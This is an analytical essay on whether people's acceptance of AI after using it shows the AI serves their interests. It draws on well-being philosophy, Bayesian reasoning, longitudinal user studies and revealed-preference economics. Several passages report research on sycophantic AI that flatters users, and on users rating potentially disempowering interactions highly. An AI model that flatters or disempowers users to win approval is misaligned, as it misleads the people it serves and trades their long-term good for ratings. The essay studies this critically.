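# Does acceptance after use show that deployed AI serves its users' interests?

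## The inference from acceptance to benefit

In technology research, acceptance means a favourable attitude to a system, or continued willing use of it, among people who have already used it. Companies, governments and researchers measure acceptance with surveys, ratings and usage logs, and many treat a rise in it as a sign that the system is good for its users. AI developers use people's approval to train systems as well as to evaluate them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) connects the common training methods to revealed preference, the economic practice of inferring what people want from what they choose.

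Research on road pricing gives a clear example of the inference. In *Explaining differences in acceptability before and acceptance after the implementation*, Schuitema, Steg and Forward (2010) surveyed people before and after Stockholm's 2006 trial of a congestion charge. Respondents favoured the charge more after the trial. They also thought it had done more to improve parking and reduce congestion and pollution, and had cost them less, than they had expected. The researchers concluded that acceptance rose because people experienced the benefits. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a chatbot. The company tracks whether users come back daily, weekly or monthly, because returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

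The argument has four steps:

1. Before they used the system, people were wary of it.
2. They used it.
3. They now accept it.
4. So the system serves their interests, meaning that it makes their lives go better for them.

A survey or a usage log can show that people were wary of a system, used it and later accepted it. Concluding that the system benefits them requires a further premise, which people who make the argument usually leave unstated. The premise is that attitudes changed because people learned through use what the system does for them, and that what they learned was correct. The Stockholm questionnaires, for example, recorded what respondents believed about parking and pollution. Such beliefs may improve because the streets improved, or because people who have accepted a charge think better of it. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations from questionnaire answers without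 some independent measure of the traffic.

The initial wariness is also milder than the argument implies, at least for AI. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 effect sizes covering more than 119,000 people and found a small, shrinking reluctance to accept AI in place of a human.

### What counts as acceptance

In *Towards defining a unified concept for the acceptability of Intelligent Transport Systems*, Vlassenroot, Brookhuis and colleagues (2010) reviewed trials of in-car devices that warn drivers who speed or physically hold them to the limit. They found little agreement on terms and proposed that "acceptability" mean people's attitude to a device before its introduction and "acceptance" their attitude afterwards. People asked about acceptability have no experience of the device and must answer from expectation, so a rise from acceptability to acceptance is a difference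 between a forecast and a judgment based on experience.

Much of the AI literature does not keep to this division. Li and colleagues define acceptance to include both favourable beliefs about an AI system and the decision to start using it, but not later, routine use. High acceptance in that sense is weak evidence of what people will think after six months.

Even among people who have used a system, researchers and companies measure at least five different things. The first is attitude, which researchers in the speed-device trials often measured with a nine-item scale that gives separate scores for usefulness and satisfaction. The second is the intention to use the system in future, which the widely used Technology Acceptance Model predicts from how useful and easy to use people think the system is. The third is continued use itself. The fourth is satisfaction as rated by users, such as the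 thumbs up that chatbot companies collect after a single answer. The fifth is the price a person would demand to give the system up for a month, which economists may ask about. Any of these can serve as an approval signal, a user response that someone treats as a judgment of the system.

Different measures of acceptance can conflict. Suppose an insurance clerk's employer has replaced its old claims software with an AI assistant. She uses the assistant all day because her job requires it, but she rates its answers two out of five and thinks the firm should have kept the old software. Yet she would want a large sum to give the assistant up, because the firm has raised her quota and she could not meet it without the assistant. A vendor could cite her hours of use and the sum she would want as proof that she accepts the assistant, while a critic could cite her rating and opinion to argue that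 she doesn't. OpenAI faces a similar problem when it treats returning to ChatGPT as a good sign but also says that less time in the product often means the product worked.

### Three accounts of a person's interests

What acceptance can show also depends on what well-being is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows the standard division of accounts into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

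Hedonists hold that a person's interests consist in the balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, a user who reports enjoying a system is reporting on what matters, and nobody is better placed to do so. But hedonists add up pleasure and pain across a whole life, while a rating covers one conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants on sycophantic AI, meaning AI that agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. When participants could choose among response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because of the quality of its advice. Over three weeks, users of such a system also became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. A hedonist has to weigh that loss against the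 pleasure of feeling understood, and the participants' preference doesn't show which is larger.

Many philosophers think hedonism leaves something out even when it adds up pleasure and pain correctly. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives a person any experience she likes, such as writing a great novel, while she lies connected to it and believes the experience is real. She would accept the machine completely, but if she wanted to write a novel, she would not have got what she wanted.

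That thought leads to desire theories, on which people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* explains that on such theories satisfied preferences constitute welfare, whereas other approaches treat preferences only as evidence of it. If only present desires matter, a user who wants a system and has it is to that extent better off, and the argument from acceptance succeeds almost by definition.

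A case from Derek Parfit makes this simple version hard to defend. A free and plentiful drug produces a strong desire for itself every morning. Taking it brings no pleasure, and going without it brings severe suffering. An addict satisfies a strong desire every day, yet it is hard to see what reason anyone has to start. Desire theorists can respond by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, including the desire not to become an addict. A second problem is that people can choose out of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk because he has no conception of life as a cook or a gardener. Desire theorists answer by counting what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts. On that version, experience with an AI strengthens the argument from acceptance, since a student who has spent a year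 with an AI tutor knows what the tutor is like, though she may still have no idea how much a human teacher would have taught her.

Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. A user can lose some of these goods without noticing and go on approving of the system. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) addresses such losses, contrasting the immediate value of AI systems with possible long-term harm to cognitive capacity, relationships, emotional well-being, and agency and identity. *Position* (2026), drawing on Aristotle and Martha Nussbaum, also treats immediate satisfaction as an incomplete and sometimes misleading proxy. Some philosophers prefer a hybrid view, on which knowledge or friendship benefits a person only if she also enjoys or wants it. On that view, acceptance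 is necessary for benefit but not sufficient, and a user's settled dislike of a system would count heavily against the claim that it benefits her.

A company or a government could try to avoid the dispute by treating choices as evidence of well-being, whatever well-being turns out to be. The philosopher Daniel Hausman proposed this approach for policymakers. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, lists the three conditions it requires: people have true beliefs about the feasible alternatives, they judge competently what is good for them, and they choose with their own good in view. The insurance clerk doesn't meet the third condition, because she uses the assistant to keep to her employer's rules. Hersch objects that the same reasoning equally supports other measures, such as life-satisfaction surveys, so it gives no reason to favor choices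 when the measures disagree. Choices can also conflict with one another. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replied that someone still has to show that preferences are reliable evidence.

### How much a rise in acceptance proves

Reliability of this kind has a standard measure, the likelihood ratio: how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that a system serves its users, and the observation is that acceptance rose after they used it. Bayes' rule connects the two:

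odds of benefit after the observation = odds of benefit before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose 100 of 200 AI systems serve their users and the other 100 do not. Before seeing any acceptance data, an observer should give each system a 50% chance of serving its users. If acceptance rises for 80 of the systems that serve their users and 60 of those that do not, the likelihood ratio is 80/60, or about 1.33. Of the 140 systems with rising acceptance, 80 serve their users, so the probability rises from 50% to 57%. If acceptance instead rises for only 20 of the systems that do not serve their users, the ratio is 4 and the probability rises to 80%.

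| Acceptance rises where the system serves users | Acceptance rises where it does not | Likelihood ratio of a rise | Probability of benefit after a rise | Probability of benefit after no rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% | 20% |
| 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 57% | 33% |
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 43% | 67% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds generally. The inference depends on how often acceptance rises without benefit, as well as how often it rises with benefit. When acceptance rises for most systems, whether or not they benefit users, a failure to rise is more informative than a rise. In the 80/60 case, a rise increases the probability of benefit by seven points, while no rise reduces it by seventeen.

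Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) gives an example in which the ratio is 1. An insurer automatically enrols Mary in a cheap health plan with thin coverage, and she likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the insurer had instead enrolled her in an expensive plan with generous coverage, she would have liked that one equally well. Because she would have approved of either plan, we cannot infer from her approval which is better for her. Sunstein adds that such approval is still useful because it rules out arrangements that people dislike once they have them.

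The conclusion also depends on the person's prior probability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* explains rests on considerations separate from the new evidence. Someone who initially gives a system a 20% chance of being beneficial should raise that to 25% if the likelihood ratio is 1.33, and to 50% if it is 4.

Having many satisfied users strengthens the evidence less than one might expect. If ten people's acceptance counted as ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, together they would raise a 50% probability to about 95%. But the observations are not independent if the same default setting or flattering manner led all ten to accept.

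Seven processes can raise acceptance. Through learning, users find out what a system does well and how to get it to do so. Through selection, people who dislike the system quit, which leaves a more favourable group to survey. Through habituation, repeated exposure weakens users' reactions, so that what once annoyed or frightened them stops doing so. When the system is the default, status quo bias leads people to favour it because it is already in place. In rationalization, people adjust their attitude to fit a situation they are already in. Dependence sets in when users' skills or alternatives lapse and the system becomes hard to give up. When a system flatters users, they may approve of it because they enjoy the praise.

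Learning raises acceptance mainly when a system has benefits to discover, so it raises the likelihood ratio. Selection, habituation, defaults, rationalization and dependence can all raise acceptance of a useless system as well as a useful one, so they tend to move the ratio towards 1. Habituation is a mixed case, because a fear that fades may have been groundless. Flattery could push the ratio below 1. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. This is weaker evidence than a finding of actual harm, but if the pattern extends to actual outcomes, a high rating would count slightly against a system.

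### Why users' judgments carry weight

The best case for the inference starts from what users know. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders who overrule that person must rely on general presumptions, which may be false and, even when true, are easy to misapply to individual cases. A user knows whether the assistant's draft saved her an evening and whether its advice suited the sister she was quarrelling with. A researcher with a well-being questionnaire knows neither, and must also rely on someone's decision about what counts as well-being.

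Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863) gives a reason to prefer the judgment people make after use. Mill argued that people who have experienced two pleasures are the final judges of which is better. Only people who have lived both with and without a system can compare the two from experience. If users are good at noticing when a system does nothing for them, acceptance will seldom rise for useless systems, and the likelihood ratio will be high. But Mill also required that the judges still be capable of enjoying both options, and he thought that many people who settle for lesser pleasures have already lost the capacity for greater ones.

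Mill's argument in *On Liberty* is also mainly about who should decide. He granted that adults will make mistakes in their own affairs despite advice and warning, but held that letting others constrain them for their own good is a much greater evil. Someone can accept this argument and still doubt that a given system benefits its users, who have the right to keep using it either way. A developer deciding whether to train its next model on their ratings does not overrule anyone by asking how often people give high ratings to systems that do not benefit them.

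## Whether acceptance does rise after use

The argument from acceptance to benefit depends on the factual claim that people who were wary of a system accept it once they have used it. For AI, the evidence for this is good over the first sessions of use and mixed after that. Over weeks and months, researchers have found that attitudes improved in some cases and worsened in others, and sometimes the result depended on the question they asked. Selection may also account for part of any rise a company sees among its own users.

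### The first sessions

Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski (2025) tested the claim in *Use matters*, a controlled laboratory experiment. Participants worked with unmodified ChatGPT in three semi-structured sessions of 20 minutes. The researchers compared people in different conditions rather than the same people before and after use. Using ChatGPT raised participants' acceptance of AI. Because the researchers assigned the conditions, this is better evidence that use causes acceptance than any survey of existing users.

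How people used the chatbot made a large difference to acceptance, which rose most when the researchers guided them to explore it without a practical purpose. Such exploration also encouraged solutionism, the vision of a world in which technology solves every major problem, and some participants formed uncritical beliefs about what AI will be able to do.

Both findings count against the inference from acceptance to benefit. If people accept a chatbot because they have discovered what it can do for them, acceptance should rise most among those who use it to get something done, since they can see whether it got done. A fair reply is that free exploration reveals more of a chatbot's range than a single task does. But nobody can learn from a few short conversations whether AI will solve the world's problems, so at least some of the change in attitude went beyond what the sessions could have taught.

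### From ten days to a year

*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) followed 71 computer science students in San Diego over a longer period of using GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that writes and explains code. About half had never used it. The students answered the same six questions before an 80-minute lecture on Copilot, at the end of it, and again after spending ten days using Copilot to add a feature to a real program of about 23,500 lines.

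After the lecture, 49.3% of the students said their trust in Copilot had risen and 16.9% said it had fallen. After the project, 39.4% reported a further rise and 36.6% a fall. Of the students whose trust had risen during the lecture, 40% lost some of it during the project. Teaching also contributed a good deal to the early rise. The instructor spent much of the lecture explaining and demonstrating Copilot, and the students had only about 13 minutes to try it on a small task.

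Average trust still rose slightly at each survey, though by too little to rule out chance. The question closest to acceptance was whether students had a personal preference for using Copilot. On a five-point scale where 3 is neutral, the average answer rose from 2.38, or mild reluctance, to 2.89 during the lecture and was 2.99 after the project.

The students' reasons give more support than the averages do for inferring benefit from acceptance. Among students whose trust rose during the project, 57% mentioned code that Copilot got right. Among those whose trust fell, 54% mentioned code that it got wrong, and the same share mentioned having to do part of the work themselves. One student asked Copilot for the right file many times and then had to find it by hand. Users' approval of a tool is better evidence that it benefits them if they trust it less when it fails them.

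Attitudes can also change without a matching change in behaviour. *A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (2025) describes a short course exercise after which students said they were more comfortable using generative AI in several academic situations. They reported using it more for debugging, but not for homework or programming projects. Whether acceptance rose therefore depends on whether it is measured by students' comfort with the tools or by their use of them on graded work.

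The longest of these studies began with an experiment in the summer of 2024. Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues asked 89 people to use one of four chatbots for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, for purposes such as managing stress and talking through personal struggles (*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, 2025). Another 60 people used AI and the internet as they normally would. The daily-use group became more attached to the chatbots and more satisfied with them. A year later, Suh, Hadley and Saha surveyed 114 of the 149 participants again (*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, 2026).

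The surveys scored positive and negative attitudes to AI separately. Positive attitudes barely changed during the five weeks, and negative attitudes rose slightly. Both declined over the following year. Only 30% of participants became more positive in that year and 18% more negative, while the group as a whole reported more dependence on AI.

Whether acceptance rose or fell in this panel depends on how it is measured. Positive attitudes fell from 3.90 at the end of the experiment to 3.65 a year later, but negative attitudes fell more, so the positive score minus the negative score rose from 0.36 to 0.48. It seems most likely that people's feelings about AI had weakened, which neither measure shows on its own. It is also unclear how much using AI contributed to these changes, since AI systems changed a great deal during the year and the panel included no group that avoided AI. A year later,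 the people whom the researchers had asked to use a chatbot daily did not differ reliably in their attitudes from the others.

For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a German campus three times over six months. During that time, the share using AI every day rose from 52% to 96%, and respondents came to see AI as more reliable but their data as less safe. Both changes could be sensible lessons from experience, since a person may find that a chatbot answers well and also notice how much she has told it. A single question about overall acceptance would not have shown either change.

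| Attitude and scale | First survey | Second survey | Third survey | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trust in Copilot, 1–5 (Shah and colleagues) | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 | A lecture and a ten-day project |
| Positive attitudes to AI, 1–5 (Suh and colleagues) | 3.84 | 3.90 | 3.65 | About 14 months |
| Negative attitudes to AI, 1–5 (Suh and colleagues) | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.17 | About 14 months |
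| Reliability of AI, 1–8 (Hümmer and colleagues) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 | Six months |
| Safety of data, 1–8 (Hümmer and colleagues) | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.9 | Six months |

The German figures are the weakest in the table. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, some people dropped out and others joined, and the researchers ran no significance tests. The share of respondents who considered it cheating to use AI in an academic thesis fell from 67% to 39%, then rose to 70%. Hümmer and colleagues suggest that respondents experimented for a while and then returned to stricter standards. The swing may only reflect who answered each survey, since the samples were small and their members changed.

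### Heavy use alongside worry

Surveys of the general public cover far more people, and in several countries they show that many people use AI and many worry about it. Google reported that the share of Americans using AI chatbots rose from 29% to 40% in a year, yet only 33% were more excited about AI's possibilities than concerned about its risks. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports high levels of concern among Americans, many of whom regularly use AI, including for questions about their health and budgets. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week.

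Gallup surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries for Microsoft between April and July 2026. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighed concern overall but that worry was high in Western countries. Among Americans who use AI every day, 68% said they were worried, according to the French technology site Begeek (*IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets*, 2026).

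Trends over time also differ between countries. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* compares survey results in 17 countries with those from before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and finds that people became less trusting and more worried as adoption increased. In Japan, ChatGPT and Gemini each gained 15.5 percentage points in share of users over a year, and trust rose along with use, according to Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026). Hope and anxiety can also grow together. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who say these products make them nervous rose to 52%.

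People may still warm to the particular systems they use, but usage figures don't show whether they approve of AI in general. A father who asks a chatbot for recipes every evening can be pleased with the recipes and still fear what AI will do to his children's prospects. A company that treats daily use as a sign of approval will miss whatever worries its daily users have.

Within countries, the people who use AI most do tend to trust it more. In the Gallup survey, daily users were more likely to trust AI to provide accurate information. Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, declined to conclude that using AI made them trust it. He told Gault in an interview for *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026) that experience may make people more comfortable with AI, or people who already trust AI may be more willing to use it. Something else might also cause both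 use and trust. A software engineer, for instance, may use AI because her job calls for it and trust it because she understands how it works.

In *Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence and the Effect of ChatGPT*, Sobolev and Sleboda (2025) analysed 2024 survey data on 10,035 American adults to see who would trust a diagnosis from AI at least as much as one from a human expert. After adjustment for age, sex and education, people who had used chatbots had 90% higher odds of such trust than people who had never heard of them or were unsure. Sobolev and Sleboda call this an effect of personal use, but participants were not assigned to use chatbots, so the difference in trust may have existed before use.

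Their other result makes an effect of use look small. People who had heard of chatbots but never used one also had 74% higher odds of trusting an AI diagnosis than people who had never heard of them. If 10% of people who had never heard of chatbots would trust an AI diagnosis, the two figures would correspond to about 16% of people who had only heard of chatbots and about 17% of people who had used them. Nearly all of the difference is between people who have heard of chatbots and people who haven't.

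Trust can also rise without use. Morning Consult showed 1,522 American adults 65 real examples of AI doing good, such as a tool that spotted pancreatic cancer on scans up to three years before diagnosis. Their trust in AI rose from 41% to 55% (Scribner, *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics*, 2026). Every example was favourable, so the rise measures how people respond to good news about AI. Anyone who starts using AI after reading such stories will already have that trust, and researchers who survey them later may attribute it to use.

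### Who is left to answer

Selection can make approval correlate with use and rise over time, even if no one's opinion changes. Suppose 100 people try a new AI assistant and rate it out of ten on the first day. Sixty like it and give it 7, and forty dislike it and give it 3, so the average is 5.4. Over the next month, the forty who dislike it stop using it. When the company then surveys its users, the remaining sixty give the same rating as before. The average is now 7, and the share of users who like the assistant has risen from 60% to 100%.

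The company could truthfully announce that satisfaction rose by 1.6 points in a month. Even if all sixty remaining users had begun to tire of the product and lowered their rating from 7 to 6, the average would still rise from 5.4 to 6.0, although no one thought better of the assistant than on the first day.

Worse, selection produces the largest rises in acceptance for the least popular systems. The table repeats the example with different numbers of people who dislike the assistant and leave.

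| People out of 100 who dislike it and leave | Average rating on the first day | Average among those who remain | Apparent rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| 80 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 3.2 |

Ranking these three systems by how much acceptance rises would reverse their order of benefit to users. Real users do not divide so neatly, and some leave for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a change of job. But the distortion arises whenever people who dislike a system are more likely to leave than people who like it.

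New users can distort the average in the other direction. If sixty users rate a product at 7 and sixty new users join who rate it at 5, the average falls to 6 even though nobody likes the product less than before. A product that spreads from enthusiasts to the wider public may therefore seem to be losing favour. Polls of the whole population avoid both distortions because they include people who have quit and people who never started, but they usually cannot show how any one person's opinion has changed.

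One remedy is to follow everyone who started. If the company in the example had also surveyed the forty people who left, the average would have stayed at 5.4. Researchers have to list the participants at the start and keep surveying those who stop using the system. This does not control for other changes during the study, such as a scandal or a better version of the model, which can shift everyone's attitudes.

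Random assignment deals with those changes as well. Researchers could recruit 200 volunteers, give the assistant to 100 of them at random, and question all 200 a month later. The two groups would start with similar attitudes, apart from chance differences, and would read the same news. Any reliable difference between them would then be due to being given the assistant. The researchers must count everyone who received it, including those who gave up after a day, because comparing only the persistent users with the other group would reintroduce selection bias.

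The studies of ChatGPT and Copilot are less exposed to this problem than a company's user survey. People have little opportunity to quit during a 20-minute laboratory session, though they also have little time to become frustrated. The San Diego students had to use Copilot for their project, but the results cover only those who answered all three surveys.

In the year-long panel, 35 of the 149 participants did not return. Suh and colleagues compared the same 114 people at each date, so the departures alone cannot have moved the averages. The people who left may still have changed differently from those who stayed. They were younger and more impulsive, and 74% of them had reported a mental-health condition, against 47% of those who stayed. But they probably did not cancel out the average fall of 0.25 points in positive attitudes among the 114, because their own scores would have had to rise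 by an average of about 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

Random assignment is becoming harder to arrange as AI spreads, because the comparison group has to go without the system. The 60 people in Chandra and colleagues' comparison group kept using AI as usual, so the experiment could test only the effect of additional, assigned use. Companies can arrange random assignment more easily than academics, because they can release a new assistant to a random half of their customers first and then survey both halves, including the customers who switched it off.

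## What welfare economics can infer when choices conflict

Suppose a company runs such an experiment and finds that using its assistant makes people accept it. Some of its customers will then have turned the assistant down before trying it and kept it afterwards. Economists usually judge what is good for people by what people choose, so they need a way to handle choices that conflict.

Take Ana, a translator. In March her office offers her an AI feature that drafts replies to clients, and she declines it. The office then asks everyone to try the feature for a month. In May she is free to drop it but keeps it.

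Ana's choices don't fit the standard theory of revealed preference, because she preferred doing without the feature in March and preferred having it in May. The theory assumes that someone who takes one option when she could have had another prefers the one she took, and that she won't reverse herself when she faces the same two options again. If someone's choices are consistent in this way, an economist can rank the options and count any move up the ranking as a gain for her.

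*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) distinguishes two reasons for relying on choices. One is that choices reveal aims a person already has. The other is that choices deserve respect whatever lies behind them, so "she prefers x" only means "she picks x". Ana's reversal is a problem for both. If she has a settled aim, at least one of her choices failed to reveal it. If her choices define what is better for her, the definition contradicts itself.

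### Ranking only what people never reverse

Bernheim and Rangel take the second view and keep the part of a person's choices that contains no conflict. They describe each choice situation by the set of options open to the person, given the information available to her, and by an "ancillary condition", which other economists call a frame. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation that may affect what she picks but that an outsider judging her welfare would treat as irrelevant, such as the time at which she chooses or which option is labeled "status quo".

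To separate frames from features of the options, they ask what would change if someone else chose for her. If a planner has to give her either a red car or a green one, each car's colour is the same whoever decides, so colour is a feature of the options. The fact that she is choosing in the evening no longer applies once the planner decides, so it is a frame.

They then define a relation, P*:

x P* y if, in every choice situation that counts, she never chooses y when x is available

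When x P* y holds, a person "unambiguously" chooses x over y. The relation cannot form a cycle. If a ranked above b, b above c, and c above a, she could not choose any of the three when offered all of them, but she has to choose something.

P* also never ranks an available option above the one a person chose. It ranks y above x only if she never picks x when y is available, so picking x from a set that contains y rules out that ranking. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* includes every comparison that any rival criterion with this property makes, and more. An economist who wants to rank further options must therefore be willing to say that some people chose wrongly.

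If Ana had wanted the feature in both March and May, P* would rank having it above not having it, and the ranking would be reversed if she had refused it both times. Since she refused it once and kept it once, P* ranks neither option above the other.

A rise in acceptance comes from people like Ana. Customers who always wanted the assistant or never wanted it give the same answer before and after, so they add nothing to the rise. P* can be used to judge what is better for those customers, but not for people like Ana, whose change of mind the argument from acceptance treats as evidence.

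One way to resolve the conflict doesn't require overruling Ana. Bernheim and Rangel define options by the information available, so in March she turned down a feature of unknown quality, and in May she kept a feature she knew. If only her information changed, she faced different options on the two dates and never reversed herself, and her May choice is the only one she has made about the feature as she now knows it. But by May the feature was also the status quo, and she had grown used to it. Her two choices alone don't show which of these changes led her to keep it.

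### When an economist may set a choice aside

P* ranks more options when fewer choice situations count, so when choices conflict, an economist can exclude some situations to get a ranking. Bernheim and Rangel ask for a stated reason for excluding a situation, and the reason they favour is that the person misperceived her options. She may have attended to only a few of them, failed to remember relevant facts, wrongly forecast the consequences, or learned more slowly from experience than the information allowed. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, which does not show that the visitors prefer to be hit by a car.

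Their more demanding case is addiction. They draw on neuroscience to argue that repeated use of an addictive substance disrupts how the brain forecasts rewards when the user meets cues associated with the substance. They would therefore disregard choices the addict makes when those cues are present and rely on choices made elsewhere, such as committing in advance to staying away. In other cases, simpler evidence can be enough, such as a person saying that she misunderstood what she was choosing or a short test showing that she had missed something important.

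Some choices before use meet this standard. If Ana declined the feature because she thought it would send replies without asking her, even though the sign-up page plainly stated that it would not, she misperceived the offer. An economist can then disregard her refusal and rely on her choice in May. But ignorance alone is not a mistake of this kind. If nobody could have told her in March how good the drafts would be, she was right to treat the feature as a gamble and may have had good reason to refuse it.

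Choices after use can fail the same test. She may have kept the feature because she didn't know she could turn it off, or because she had forgotten how little time her replies used to take. In either case, an analyst should disregard her later choice. The addiction argument could also apply to an AI system, but only with evidence, beyond heavy use alone, that using it had damaged people's ability to foresee what they would get from it.

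So there is no basis for excluding all of the earlier choices or all of the later ones. A company that wanted to rely on the later choices could at least test its customers' understanding at both dates by asking what the feature does, what they give up by using it and how to stop using it. If the people who changed their minds had also corrected false beliefs about the feature by the second date, the company would have a reason to disregard their earlier refusals.

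Economists cannot easily resolve the conflict by following a person's usual choice or by asking her which choice to trust. Following the usual choice would favour acceptance almost automatically, since someone who opens an assistant every working day has chosen it dozens of times and refused it once. Bernheim and Rangel object that there is no neutral way to count choice situations, and that people may judge best in the rare situation. If an economist asks Ana which of her two choices to trust, her answer is one more choice, which she makes either before or after using the feature. The economist would need a reason from outside her choices to give that answer special authority, and could go on to ask which of her answers about her choices to trust.

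### Choices that follow the default

Applying P* also requires knowing what the same person would choose in each situation, but a company often sees each customer choose only once. Goldin and Reck (2018) developed a method for such data in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, with defaults as their main example.

Suppose a company randomly divides its customers into two halves. An AI feature is off by default for one half, and 30% of them turn it on. It is on by default for the other half, and 90% of them leave it on. If these choices reveal preferences, the first result implies that most customers don't want the feature, and the second implies that nearly all of them do.

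Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

1. The default does not affect which option a person prefers to end up with.
2. Which default a person gets is unrelated to what she would choose, as when a company assigns defaults at random.
3. Anyone who would choose the same option under both defaults prefers that option.
4. The default never pushes anyone the other way. Nobody turns the feature on when it is off but would also turn it off when it is on.

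Under these assumptions, anyone who goes against the default must be a consistent chooser. The 30% who turned the feature on would have kept it if it had been on by default, and the 10% who turned it off would have left it off if it had been off by default. Since the company formed the two halves at random, both shares apply to all its customers, and the remaining 60% must be people who keep whichever default the company sets.

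| Customers | Share | When the feature is off by default | When it is on by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently want it | 30% | Turn it on | Keep it |
| Consistently refuse it | 10% | Leave it off | Turn it off |
| Follow the default | 60% | Leave it off | Keep it |

The share of consistent choosers who want the feature is then

30% ÷ (30% + 10%) = 75%

The share of all customers who want the feature may differ from 75%. It is 30% + 60% × s, where s is the share of default followers who want the feature. The experiment places no limit on s, so the true figure could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the followers want it, to 90%, if all of them do. If the fourth assumption also fails, because some people reject whatever a company sets for them, the range widens to between 20% and 100%.

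Goldin and Reck's own data give reason to doubt that the followers resemble everyone else, as the 75% estimate assumes. They studied a large American health-care and insurance firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan by default in 1998. Participation was 49.1% when employees had to sign up and 85.9% when they had to opt out. By the same arithmetic, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those wanted to be in the plan. But in groups of employees where more people followed the default, a smaller share of the consistent choosers wanted the pension. After adjusting for pay, age, sex and race, Goldin and Reck estimated that 70.9% of the followers wanted it. When they assumed instead that people follow a default because little is at stake for them, the estimate fell to 56.1%.

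A company can learn more about the followers by making the default easier to change. Suppose it moves the switch for its AI feature from a buried menu to the home screen for a random half of each group. Among customers with the prominent switch, 40% turn the feature on when it is off by default, and 70% keep it when it is on by default. Consistent wanters have risen from 30% to 40% of customers, and consistent refusers from 10% to 30%. The prominent switch has led another 30% of customers to decide for themselves, and only a third of them want the feature. The possible share of all customers who want the feature narrows to between 40% and 70%. Goldin and Reck show that this reasoning holds as long as the easier switch doesn't change what anyone prefers or turn a consistent chooser into a follower.

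The third assumption is the most likely to fail for AI. If a chatbot flatters people, many may choose it under either default, and the method will treat them all as having good reason to. Goldin and Reck state that their method can correct only for mistakes caused by the frame they observe.

Nor can a company simply replace the default with "has tried the feature" and do the same calculation on choices before and after use. The fourth assumption would fail because use pushes people in both directions, as it did with the San Diego students' trust in Copilot. Use can also change how much a feature benefits someone, since she may get better at working with it or worse at working without it.

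### Whether there is a true preference to find

Goldin and Reck assume that each default follower prefers one of the two options, even though her choices don't show which. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reject assumptions of this kind. They criticize economists who treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to work out what people would have chosen without them. In their view, this approach pictures a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. These economists study the psychology of the shell but assume, without showing it, that there is an agent inside with consistent preferences.

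One of their examples is an experiment in which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what price they would sell it back. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, yet the median value was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. Infante and colleagues accept that being told a mug is already yours is a poor reason to value it twice as much. But this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In another experiment, office workers picked a snack for the following week, and those who chose late in the afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry, picked unhealthy snacks more often. Here too, we can know why the choices differ without knowing whether an apple or a chocolate bar is the correct choice.

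If they are right, a customer who has never thought about an AI feature, and would go along with either setting, may have no preference for the company to discover. The range from 30% to 90% may then not reflect ignorance of what customers prefer. Ana, too, may have had no settled view of the feature in March that her choice in May could confirm or contradict.

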